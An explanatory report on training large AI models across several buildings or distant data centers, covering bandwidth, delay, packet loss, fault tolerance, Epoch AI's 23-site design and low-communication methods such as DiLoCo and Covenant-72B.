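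Li and colleagues say that these runs, with about 100,000 chips, have had high utilization since the pretraining of Llama 4. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak FLOP per second that a run turns into useful training work. Li and colleagues give no figure for it, so the utilization lost by using several buildings is not public. The buildings are close enough that the propagation delay is negligible in a step of many seconds. Meta's production experience is therefore good evidence that synchronous training works across neighboring buildings with limited bandwidth between them, but it is little evidence about distances of hundreds of kilometers.

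To study longer links, Meta built a testbed of H100 clusters. Engineers can create a bottleneck between two clusters by disconnecting some of the cables. The oversubscription is 1:1.33 with all 48 links in use and 1:16 with only four. Engineers can also route the traffic through spools of up to 500 km of fiber, which delay the light as a real cable of that length would.

The testbed's published results at 500 km are timings of single exchanges, between two chips or among 16. Exchange time rose in a straight line with distance, as the formula above predicts, except for a 2-gigabyte exchange among 16 chips, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 km because it strained the memory set aside for communication. Li and colleagues compared complete training steps under different configurations with the clusters only 10 km apart.

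### Data or pipeline parallelism between buildings

Li and colleagues compared data parallelism with pipeline parallelism across the link between buildings. For a dense model with 17 billion parameters, the two performed about equally well up to an oversubscription of 1:4, but data parallelism was 28% faster at 1:16. For a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters and 128 experts (alternative sub-networks), pipeline parallelism was 49% faster at 1:16.

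The amounts of data explain the reversal. In data parallelism, leaving aside how the chips within a building share the work, each layer of a dense model contributes an amount proportional to

4*d*² + 3*df*

where *d* is how many numbers represent a token between layers and *f* is the inner width of the layer. With *E* experts, the second term becomes 3*dfE*, with *f* now the width of a single expert. Going from 16 experts to 128 makes that term eight times larger.

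In a pipeline, the size of each message is proportional to *d* × *s* × *m*, where *s* is the length of a text sequence and *m* is the number of sequences in a micro-batch. Message size does not depend on the number of experts, but the pipeline sends messages for every micro-batch and every stretch of layers. The dense model had 44 micro-batches per step and one layer in each stretch, so its pipeline used the long link many times per step, while data parallelism needed only two rounds of communication.

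The ranking can also change for the same model. When Li and colleagues halved the dense model's batch, which also halved the number of micro-batches, the gap closed. With still smaller batches, the pipeline was faster. The pipeline also benefits from longer stretches of layers and from schedules that pass back and forth through the groups of chips instead of jumping from the last group to the first.

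Both percentages come from small experiments, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The dense model ran on 64 H100s in a research cluster, where software limited bandwidth to imitate links between buildings, and the mixture-of-experts model ran on 128. In a simulation based on a production job with 100,000 chips, the pipeline was at most 6.6% slower than data parallelism, even at four times the usual oversubscription. Meta does not disclose the usual ratio.

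Data parallelism copes with distance when a few participants exchange large pieces of data, as the hierarchical scheme arranges. In another of their simulations, which had 1,024 chips in each data-parallel ring, a delay of 1 millisecond between buildings slowed training sharply. Each chip sent only a tiny piece of data at a time, so the delay made up most of the communication time. Each step also involved 62 separate exchanges.

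### Packet loss

Networks send data in packets, and the share lost is more than 20 times as high between Meta's regions as inside a building. The usual recovery method, go-back-N, makes the sender resend the lost packet and everything it sent after it. The sender needs at least a round trip to detect a loss, so each lost packet causes a longer delay on a longer link.

Li and colleagues simulated this for a dense model. The table shows how much longer a training step takes when the delay between buildings rises from 50 microseconds (about 10 km of fiber) to 1 millisecond (about 200 km).

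| Method between buildings | No packet loss | 0.02% of packets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 7% | 30% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 10% | 93% |

The pipeline is affected more because it uses the link more often, and any late message can leave the next group of chips idle. A loss rate of 0.02% is also fairly mild. Li and colleagues cite rates of 0.1% to 10% for other networks between distant regions, though a dedicated link for AI training should have a lower loss rate than a shared one.

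One suggestion for links longer than about 20 km is to send some redundant data, so that the receiver can reconstruct a lost packet without waiting for a new copy. Networks can also prevent some losses by signaling senders to pause when buffers fill up. The optical network that Dai and colleagues used does this, and when the researchers halved the speed of a switch port, no packets had to be resent. Pausing prevents losses from congestion, but not from a damaged cable.

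Ordinary network cards can also limit a long link. To balance the load, a card may spread the packets of one message over several paths, but it must then track every packet the receiver has not confirmed. One Nvidia card can track 512 such packets per connection, or about 2 megabytes. Li and colleagues calculate that at a delay of 1 millisecond, this caps each connection at 16 gigabits per second, however much capacity the fiber has. Opening more connections raises the total speed until the cards and switches run out of resources.

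### Keeping each copy of the model in one building

Even when the network works perfectly, one broken chip forces a fully synchronous run to restart from a checkpoint. Meta lost 3% to 5% of its time to such restarts on about 32,000 chips. For 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, so the run would make progress only 44% of the time.

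One solution is to train 10 to 20 copies of the model, with all the chips for each copy in the same building. Tensor and pipeline parallelism stay within a copy, so only gradients cross between buildings, mostly while the backward pass is still running. If a chip breaks, the system removes the affected copy and the others keep training.

Bringing the copy back is harder, because the rest of the run has kept training without it. Suppose the healthy copies are working on step 100. The returning copy downloads the model's state after step 99 from one of them, and at the end of step 100 it contributes a gradient of zero. It then receives the same combined gradient as the other copies and applies it to the same parameters, so all the copies are identical when they begin step 101.

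Salpekar and colleagues tested the system on 98,000 H100s in four nearby buildings, using 12 copies of a dense model with several trillion parameters. A normal step took about 20 seconds. The delay between chips in different buildings was 30 times the delay within a rack, and the oversubscription was 1:2.8. When there were no failures, the system was as fast as ordinary training.

They estimate that it would raise the productive share of the run from 44% to 80%. In every 18 minutes, the run would spend 8 minutes with all 12 copies working, 3 minutes stopped and 7 minutes with 11 copies working, and (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 is 80%. (The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give only 68%.) The 3 minutes appear to assume two fixes that the engineers made after the test. During the test, training stopped for about 3 minutes when they removed a copy and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined.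 With those stops, the same formula still gives about 72%.

While a copy is missing, each step uses less data, so training no longer exactly matches an uninterrupted run. In experiments with small models on 256 chips, Salpekar and colleagues found some fluctuation during training but no distinguishable difference in the final models, even after removing three copies at once. They could do only one short run at full scale.

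The same design would suit distant sites. If a site lost its power or its link, its own copies would drop out of the run and the other sites could continue. But the long links between sites would add failures. Network switches and cables caused just 5.3% of the interruptions in Meta's run on 32,000 chips, but that run had no links hundreds of kilometers long.

### Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn

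Nvidia has published a comparison of training at one site and across two distant ones. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in an Oracle data center in Chicago. It then repeated the run with half the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, using the hierarchical exchange and overlapping it with computation. Utilization was 51% at the single site and 49% across the two.

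Nvidia gives the distance as about 1,000 km and the measured round trip as 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for that length of fiber. The cable probably takes a much longer route than the straight line, and switches and other equipment add some delay. If the fiber caused all of the delay, the route would be 2,100 km long. The experiment was therefore a harder test of delay than the distance suggests.

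This run needed much less bandwidth than a frontier run would. Meta's test used 32 times as many chips. With the same type of chip and the same batch, that many chips would finish each step in about 1/32 of the time, so the link would need 32 times the bandwidth. Developers can offset this with larger batches only up to a point, because very large batches use training data less efficiently.

Nvidia also sells the chips and network equipment for such runs, and its account omits the bandwidth between the sites, the packet loss, and how long each step and the whole run took, which an outsider would need to judge the result. The number of chips is also inconsistent, since a table lists 375 servers with eight chips each, or 3,000 in total.

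Still, the result agrees with the arithmetic. A frontier run with 20-second steps would lose about 0.1% of its time if it waited for a full 21-millisecond round trip in every step. Delay alone is therefore unlikely to stop synchronous training over 1,000 km. It remains untested whether a long link can carry the gradients of 100,000 chips for months without losing too many packets or failing too often.

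### WhiteFiber's 83 km link

Vendors of network equipment already advertise distant data centers that behave as a single cluster. For its Spectrum-XGS network, Nvidia counts anything over 500 meters as "long distance". WhiteFiber's link is much longer, but the claims about it concern the network, and neither WhiteFiber nor its supplier DriveNets has reported training a model over it.

DriveNets (2026) announced the link as the industry's first commercial deployment of its kind, "proven at production scale rather than in a lab," but WhiteFiber attributes the same results to R&D testing and says the commercial launch is still to come. DriveNets' announcement gives the bandwidth as 111.2 terabits per second, while another DriveNets page and WEKA give 136. Either would be ample for a gradient of 6.5 trillion bits, which would take about 50 to 60 milliseconds to send.

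StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* reports WhiteFiber's statement that the link's delay is within 8% of the physical limit. That fits the guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, since light needs 0.83 milliseconds.

DriveNets also promises zero packet loss, which would matter more for training than removing the last few microseconds of delay. To validate the link, the companies compared how chips performed in two racks at one site and in two racks at different sites. Because the link had only one rack at each end, the comparison did not test it with thousands of chips sending their gradients at the same moment.

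## Could a 10-gigawatt run be spread over 23 sites?

A 10-gigawatt training run could, in theory, be spread over 23 sites. In October 2025 Epoch AI published a design for one by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, with the sites in the eastern United States and joined by 4,800 km of fiber. They calculated that exchanging gradients would lengthen the run by at most 5% and that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

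The cost estimate leaves out long-distance transceivers. Including them would raise the network's cost to about 3% of the construction cost, which is still affordable. The time estimate is less certain because it assumes that each training step uses 1.1 billion tokens, about 17 times as many as DeepSeek used per step to train its V3 model.

### The sites and the run

To find sites, Epoch AI looked for gas power plants that seldom run at full output, and treated each plant's unused capacity as a rough sign of how much power is available nearby. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland has the most unused capacity, nearly 800 megawatts, because it runs only when demand peaks and generates about 2% of what it could in a year. The other 22 plants have between 300 and about 700 megawatts each.

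The listed capacities add up to 10,031 megawatts, so the design has almost no reserve. Judging by their coordinates, two of the plants in Georgia are about 300 meters apart and two in New Jersey are about 1 km apart, which leaves 21 separate locations. Epoch AI doesn't expect these particular plants to be available. It argues only that companies should be able to find this much power in places like them. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimated that a network of sites across the United States could support 2 to 45 gigawatts.

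Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 server racks, or 3.7 million chips. Each rack can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second at its peak. With 30% utilization over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is

51,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI rounds this to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times its estimate for Grok 4, the largest run it knew of at the time. Its example is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training it would also take 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

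Nobody has done a training run close to this size. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in the study's comparison, has 2 trillion parameters and trained on a little over 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI concedes that it's unclear what a developer would do with so much computing power. Much of it would probably go to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, which are easier to divide among sites than pre-training, so the study uses a single long pre-training run as a stress test.

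### One step and one exchange

Dividing 2,000 trillion tokens into batches of 1.1 billion gives about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the chips must complete one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI aimed to keep the exchange of gradients below 5% of that time, or roughly a quarter of a second. Even if the chips stopped computing during each exchange, the run would take at most 105 days.

The sites form a ring like the one Meta's engineers describe, but send data both ways around it. Partial sums for each piece of the gradient travel in from both directions until they meet, and the finished sum then travels back out. Each link carries slightly less than one full gradient in each direction, about half of what it would carry in a one-way ring.

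At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits. Sending it over a link of 6 petabits per second takes 0.19 seconds, and light takes at least another 0.024 seconds to travel through 4,800 km of fiber. The study rounds the total to 0.22 seconds, or 4.6% of a step. If the fiber delay were twice that minimum, as it was in Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn, the exchange would take about 5% of a step.

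Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. That looks less extreme now that Meta has described links of 16 to 48 petabits per second between its regions, though it hasn't said how long they are. The servers could also handle this traffic. The smallest site in the design would have about 1,530 racks, with network ports for 44 petabits per second, and its two links together would need 12.

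### Where the batch of 1.1 billion tokens comes from

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but with diminishing returns, since more and more of the text points in a direction that the rest of the batch has already revealed. Researchers call the size at which the returns fall off sharply the critical batch size. Epoch AI took its figure from a formula that Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, fitted to experiments at the chip company Cerebras:

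critical batch = 0.0471 × *D*^0.462

*D* is the number of training tokens, and the result is in sequences of 2,048 tokens. For 2,000 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 550,000 sequences, or 1.13 billion tokens.

That is a very long extrapolation. Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 models, the largest with 3.3 billion parameters. Their largest dataset had 549 billion tokens, but they tried only one batch size on it, and estimating a critical batch size requires several. The largest dataset on which they compared more than two batch sizes had 140 billion tokens, and the design requires about 14,000 times as many.

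The general shape of the law has better support. An earlier study with a different setup found almost the same exponent, 0.47, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the critical batch grows with the amount of data and hardly at all with model size. But direct evidence at large scale is hard to get because, according to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the cost of experiments has severely limited research on the best batch size.

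Training at the critical batch size is also expensive. In the formula that Bergsma and colleagues use, reaching a given level of performance with batch size *B* takes

*D* = *D*min × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)

tokens, where *D*min is the number that a run with small batches would need. At the critical size, the run needs twice as many tokens. If a developer is willing to use only 20% more, the batch has to be a fifth as large, or about 220 million tokens.

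The table applies the design's numbers to three batch sizes. It keeps the total at 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days of computing and assumes that none of the exchange overlaps with computation. The last column uses the formula above with a critical batch of 1.1 billion.

| Tokens per batch | Updates | Computing time per step | Exchange, relative to computing time | Tokens needed, relative to the minimum |
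|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds | 5% | 2.00 |
| 220 million | 9.1 million | 0.95 seconds | 23% | 1.20 |
| 63 million (DeepSeek-V3) | 32 million | 0.27 seconds | 81% | 1.06 |

With DeepSeek's batch size, the run would take about 180 days instead of 105. No amount of bandwidth would bring it within the 5% target, because 5% of 0.27 seconds is 14 milliseconds and light takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. With a batch of 220 million tokens, the run could meet the target in principle, but each link would need about 50 petabits per second, which is more than all the network ports at the smallest site could handle.

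As the last two columns show, a larger batch reduces the slowdown from exchanges but increases the slowdown from batch size. Multiplying the two effects gives the time each run would need to reach the same performance, relative to an ideal run with small batches and instant exchanges. That is about 2.1 times as long for the largest batch, 1.5 for the middle one and 1.9 for the smallest. The largest batch is therefore the slowest of the three, even though it loses the least time to exchanges.

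Epoch AI's 5% therefore captures the full effect of distance only if a single campus would use the same large batch. A campus with faster links could use a smaller batch and finish training with fewer tokens. It is hard to say how much smaller, because 3.7 million chips need a lot of text in every step to stay busy, wherever they are.

Overlapping the gradient exchange with computation would greatly reduce the time chips sit idle. Epoch AI deliberately assumes no overlap and calls that assumption pessimistic. The exchange could run during the backward pass, which does about two-thirds of the arithmetic in a step. With batches of 220 million tokens, the backward pass lasts about 0.63 seconds, nearly three times as long as the exchange. With 63 million, it lasts 0.18 seconds, so even perfect overlap would leave the chips idle for about 0.04 seconds in every step, or 15% of the computing time.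 These are best cases. If each group of chips works through its share of the batch in several micro-batches, the gradient is complete only during the last of them, which leaves less time for overlap.

A batch of a few hundred million tokens with good overlap would probably work better on this network than one of 1.1 billion tokens with no overlap. The smaller batch would still be several times larger than DeepSeek's.

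The choice of model also makes the stress test a little easier. The imaginary model is trained on 500 tokens per active parameter, while the usual rule of thumb for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation is about 20. Under that rule, the same computation would train a model with 20 trillion active parameters (360 trillion in total) on 400 trillion tokens. The critical batch would fall to roughly half a billion tokens, and the exchange would take almost 9% as long as the computing. Still, 500 isn't unreasonable, because developers often train on extra data to get smaller models that are cheaper to run.

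### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for cable and $120 million for switches. Almost all of the cable's cost comes from laying it underground, which costs about $53,000 per kilometer. At 51 terabits per second per fiber pair, each link needs about 117 pairs, which together cost $6,700 per kilometer. Doiron (2026), a vice president at the equipment maker Nokia, writes that newer systems can carry nearly 100 terabits per second on one pair. However, halving the number of fibers would save only about $16 million.

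The estimate does not list long-haul transceivers, which convert a switch's electrical signals into light that can travel hundreds of kilometers and convert incoming light back into electrical signals. If each transceiver handles 800 gigabits per second, a link of 6 petabits per second needs 7,500 at each end, and the 23 links in the ring need 345,000 in total.

Cignal AI's *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025) forecasts sales of more than 200,000 such modules for more than $1 billion, which suggests a rough price of $5,000 each. At that price, the modules for the ring would cost about $1.7 billion, four times Epoch AI's entire network budget. The forecast includes shorter-range modules, so the kind needed here may cost more, though a customer ordering this many might get a discount.

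The distance between sites should not be a problem. Nokia Bell Labs' *Infinite Capacity Engine*, a product page, claims a range of more than 1,700 km for an 800-gigabit module. Neighboring sites are about 210 km apart on average, and the coordinates imply that connecting the southern sites to the rest requires at least one stretch of over 600 km.

Getting enough modules might be harder, because the ring would use more than the forecast expected the entire industry to ship in 2026. According to Cignal AI's *Coherent Pluggable Revenue Approaches $2 Billion in 2025* (2026), network operators spent $1.8 billion in 2025 on modules of this general type bought directly from suppliers. The ring's modules would cost nearly that much. But production is growing, and shipments of the longer-range type surged in early 2026 as Meta began the first large scale-across deployments, according to Cignal AI's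 *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026).

The total also leaves out amplifiers, though every fiber needs its own amplification along the route. In a footnote, Epoch AI puts amplifiers at $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or $2.4 million to $4.8 million in all, and treats that as too small to matter. If the estimate covers one fiber pair, amplifiers for all 117 pairs would cost about $280 million to $560 million. If it covers the whole cable, it allows only a few hundred dollars per amplifier, which seems far too little.

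| Item | In Epoch AI's total? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of cable | yes | $256 million |
| 117 fiber pairs | yes | $32 million |
| 236 switches at each of 23 sites | yes | $117 million |
| 345,000 transceivers | no | about $1.7 billion |
| Amplifiers, if the price is per fiber pair | no | $280–560 million |

The total comes to between $2.4 billion and $2.7 billion.

For the data centers themselves, Epoch AI gives a price of about $12 million per megawatt but a total of $90 billion, where simple multiplication by 10,000 megawatts would give $120 billion. The price is per megawatt of computing equipment, while the 10 gigawatts also include cooling and other losses. The study assumes that a site draws 1.35 watts for every watt that reaches the equipment, which leaves 7.4 gigawatts for computing and a cost of about $89 billion. (A footnote has 7.7 gigawatts, apparently a slip.)

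Including the missing items raises the network's cost from less than 1% of the cost of the buildings to about 3%. The racks would cost another $150 billion, so the network would cost about 1% as much as the buildings and racks together. A developer that could pay for those would be very unlikely to abandon the project over the cost of the network.

### Delay and lost packets

The design has attracted little published criticism. A simulation by Papavasileiou and colleagues at Corning comes closest to contradicting it, concluding that the best distance between two AI clusters is 10 to 100 km, though it isn't a response to Epoch AI. The simulated chips wait for the signal at every layer, while Epoch AI counts the 24-millisecond delay once per step. With 100 consecutive waits, the delays would add up to 2.4 seconds, half the length of a step. Software that keeps many exchanges in progress at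 once can avoid most of this delay.

Papavasileiou and colleagues also found that distance between sites hinders training less when the model is larger, and the model here would be hundreds of times larger than the biggest one they simulated. But a developer building 10 gigawatts of data centers would probably use chips faster than the GB200. Those chips would finish their computation sooner, which would leave less time for the sites to exchange data while the chips are still working.

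Packet loss could be a bigger problem than delay. Epoch AI assumes that fewer than one in 10¹⁵ bits arrives damaged, which would mean resending about one packet per exchange and would take about a millisecond. Meta's engineers simulated a loss of 0.02% of packets between buildings. At that rate, a link in this network would lose nearly 7 million 4-kilobyte packets in every exchange. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI's covers only transmission errors, while most loss in busy networks comes from overflowing switches. The design needs a network that almost never overflows, and the study doesn't explain how to achieve that with 23 sites sending at full speed.

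### Running 23 sites as one machine

Epoch AI lists extra points of failure as a drawback of its design, but most failures would have little to do with the distance between sites. At the failure rate per chip that Meta's engineers expect, a run on 3.7 million chips would have a failure about every 30 seconds, or every six training steps. A run of this size would have to continue without the failed parts even on a single campus.

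Long-haul links would add few failures by comparison, but each would affect a whole site or more. One cut cable would turn the ring into a line that still connects every site. A second cut would split the network in two.

Power supply complicates scheduling. Developers may get connected to the grid sooner if they agree to use less power when demand peaks, and Epoch AI mentions 22 hours a year. That is about 6 hours per site during a 100-day run. If no two sites cut power at the same time and every site had to wait for the one with reduced power, the run would lose nearly 6% of its time, more than the allowance for exchanging gradients. Epoch AI suggests changing how much of each batch goes to each site. The other 22 sites could then take over that site's work, and the loss would be about 0.25%.

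The sites lie in nine states, from Wisconsin to New Jersey and Georgia, which would multiply the number of permits needed. The cable is not an unusual project, since its length of about 3,000 miles is less than half of what Zayo plans to build in its deal with Nvidia.

The developer would also commit tens of billions of dollars to sites that might not suit a future training method, though Epoch AI thinks current trends favor distributed sites.

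Dividing the run much further would take a different design. With more than 1,000 sites, the delays at each stop would add up, and the developer would have to economize on bandwidth and switches. Epoch AI sees little benefit in data centers that small, "except perhaps for concealing them."

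## Can sites train together while communicating far less?

Sites can train one model together while exchanging data tens or hundreds of times less often than in synchronous training. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their copies. This changes the mathematics of training and can make the model worse. Nobody has published a test of how much worse the model gets near frontier scale. The largest well-documented low-communication run used about a thousandth of the computation of a frontier run.

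### How DiLoCo works

Most current methods build on DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Suppose *M* sites start with identical copies of a model whose parameters are θ. One round has four parts:

1. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps with an ordinary optimizer. The sites exchange nothing during this time.
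2. Each site *m* subtracts its new parameters, θₘ, from the ones it started with. The difference shows how far the *H* steps moved each parameter.
3. The sites average their differences: Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(θ − θₘ).
4. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies it to θ. All sites start the next round from the result.

If the outer optimizer only subtracts Δ, the new model is the plain average of the copies. DiLoCo also uses momentum, carrying over part of the change from earlier rounds, so the model moves faster in directions that successive rounds have in common. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum produced much better models than plain averaging.

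The difference contains one number per parameter, so it is as large as a gradient, but the sites send it only once every *H* steps. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the difference is 6.5 trillion bits. If a step takes 20 seconds and two sites exchange gradients at every step, they need an average of 324 gigabits per second in each direction. With *H* = 500, they make one exchange every 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours), and the average falls to 0.65 gigabits per second. The exchange would take 11 minutes on a 10-gigabit-per-second line, so the run would lose about 6% of its time even if every chip stopped during the exchange.

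The inventors of DiLoCo went up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of performance, according to Epoch AI.

### Why copies that drift apart cost quality

In synchronous training, all copies of the model compute their gradients from the same parameters at each step. In DiLoCo, they do so only at the first step of each round, because each copy then updates its own parameters separately.

A model with a single parameter, *x*, shows why this matters. Suppose the error on site A's data is (*x* − 1)² and the error on site B's data is 3(*x* + 1)². Synchronous training would settle at *x* = −0.5, where the total error reaches its minimum of 3. If each site instead trains alone until it minimizes its own error, A ends at 1 and B at −1. Their average is 0, where the total error is 4. Another round of training and plain averaging gives the same result, because each site returns to its own optimum.

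Real runs are much less extreme. The sites usually train on similar text, and they merge their copies of the model long before any copy reaches its own optimum. But the loss tends to grow with the number of local steps and the number of copies.

Charles and colleagues measured the second effect in 2025, in a study of how DiLoCo behaves as models get larger. Epoch AI concludes from their results that using eight copies instead of one is equivalent to training with 1.5 times less computation. With a simple extrapolation, it estimates that 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as ordinary training to reach the same performance. This assumes that the computation needed rises by a factor of 1.5 each time the number of copies grows eightfold. On the same assumption, two copies would need about 14% more computation than ordinary training, and 23 copies about 84% more.

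### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because the link is idle for hours and then every site sends its entire model at once.

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and merges them in turn. With 24 fragments and *H* = 24, the sites merge one fragment at every step, and each fragment once every 24 steps. They continue training while a fragment is in transit and apply the merged version a few steps later. A short delay does little harm. According to Epoch AI, these methods, combined with rounding each number to 4 bits, reduce the bandwidth a run needs by a factor of about 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism.

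The sites still have to keep the same pace, however. If one of them slows down or fails, the others wait.

### Letting sites fall out of step

Google's next version, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes that constraint, so the copies never wait for each other. A central program, which runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, keeps the official version of the model. When a fragment is due for an update, the program collects the versions of it from the copies that are ready, merges them and sends the result back. Each copy keeps training in the meantime and replaces its own version of the fragment when the update arrives.

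Since some copies work faster than others, the program gives them different weights:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Both counts start from the last time the copy received that fragment. If two copies have each processed 12 million tokens, the first in 12 steps and the second in 24, the first gets twice the weight because it used larger batches.

The program can merge as soon as one copy has sent its results, but then it often merges only that copy's. It therefore waits briefly for others, for no longer than the copies can stay busy training. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight copies of a 2-billion-parameter model on two types of Google's TPU chips. The slowest group of chips was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. When the program waited for all eight copies, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it merged after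 the first copy's results arrived, that rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the brief wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 37.0.

Much of the paper concerns hardware failures. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across all the chips. Meta's engineers expect chips to fail less than a third as often. The researchers then trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, shrinking its batches whenever chips were out of service in the simulation. They compared eight decoupled copies of the model with ordinary data parallelism that can continue without the failed parts.

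| | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Text score, no failures | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Image score, no failures | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Text score, 1.2 million simulated chips | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Image score, 1.2 million simulated chips | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Share of chip time doing useful work, 1.2 million simulated chips | 58% | 88% |

The gain in useful time comes from splitting the chips into smaller groups, so that a failure interrupts only one of the eight copies. The system then loses about as much time as an ordinary run on 150,000 chips would. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*, a short news summary, compares the 88% with 27% for standard methods. The 27% is for a system that stops completely at every failure, so the comparison overstates the improvement over a good modern system.

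The scores show no clear loss of quality, and Douillard and colleagues found the same for ordinary models of up to 9 billion parameters and for two mixture-of-experts models. These results may still be compatible with the 1.5-fold loss of efficiency that Epoch AI derives for eight copies, because benchmark averages could miss a moderate loss. The decoupled model's text score rose to 70.1 when the researchers simulated failures on 150,000 chips. Failures are unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise. Google also merged each fragment every 24 steps, which gives the copies much less time to drift than merging every 500 steps would.

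Douillard and colleagues believe that the method improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. If so, its disadvantage could be negligible at frontier scale, but a frontier model would be hundreds of times larger than those compared here.

Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, with only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them. At 16 bits per parameter, synchronously exchanging the whole gradient over such a link would take 38 to 96 seconds at every step. If the run used the same 24 fragments as the other experiments, exchanging one fragment would take 1.6 to 4 seconds.

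NeuronFeed reports that training across eight data centers needs 0.84 gigabits per second with Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 with data parallelism. Google's bandwidth figures come from simulations. Data parallelism needs about 236 times as much bandwidth, but merging every 24 steps accounts for only a factor of 24. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from timing, because a fragment has two steps to arrive, while a gradient must arrive within a fraction of a step.

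Because the copies are independent, a developer can also add them during a run when chips elsewhere are available. Douillard and colleagues tried this with a 2-billion-parameter model, using four permanent copies and up to 12 temporary ones while keeping the total computation fixed. With 12 temporary copies, the decoupled run took 62% of its original time, compared with 80% for ordinary data parallelism under the same conditions. With one temporary copy, the decoupled run finished 10% sooner, but the ordinary run took 7% longer because reorganizing the chips took more time than the extra ones saved.

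### Covenant-72B

The largest well-documented training run on chips from many owners produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). At six FLOP per parameter per token, the run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The usual estimate for Grok 4, the largest published for a frontier run, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much.

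Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, usually with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. They trained alone for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged compressed changes to the model's parameters. The software divided most of the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took up 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block needed 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at the usual 32 bits each would have needed 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each participant stored the changes it had not sent and added most of them to its next round.

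The exchange took 70 seconds on average, and the chips spent about 94.5% of their time computing. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model over the internet, the figure was about 82%, even though participants merged their updates only once every 100 steps.

Lidin and colleagues give the participants' connection limits as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these limits don't fit the 70 seconds. Each participant's compressed changes come to about 16 gigabits, so downloading them from up to 19 others means receiving about 300 gigabits, which would take 10 minutes at the stated speed. The figures would agree if the limits were in megabytes, or if they applied to each of the eight chips separately. Either way, a participant would need about 4 gigabits per second, far more than a home connection provides.

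Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did during the run. To keep out bad contributions, a program tested whether a sample of them reduced the model's error. It penalized participants whose contributions helped more on random text than on their assigned text, since that suggested they had copied someone else's work.

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023. It scored 67.1 to LLaMA-2-70B's 65.6 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 80.6 to 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a text. LLaMA-2-70B trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but Covenant-72B had different and probably better data. The comparison shows that the method can produce a competent model of this size, but not how much better the model would have been with ordinary training.

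### Two sites on different continents

The same arithmetic applies to much longer distances. Suppose a developer trained a model with 32 billion parameters at two sites 15,000 km apart, joined by a 25 gigabit-per-second link.

Light would take at least 75 milliseconds to travel that distance in fiber, but bandwidth would be the greater obstacle. At 16 bits per parameter, the sites would need about 20 seconds to send each other a full gradient. If each training step took 20 seconds and computation paused during the exchange, exchanging gradients at every step would double the training time, while exchanging them every 24 steps would add only 4%.

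If the loss of quality stayed small, the two sites could therefore train a mid-sized model together over a link with less than 1/2,000 the capacity of the one Internet2 built between its two data centers. A frontier run is much larger. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the number Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3, would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1/176 of the estimate for Grok 4.

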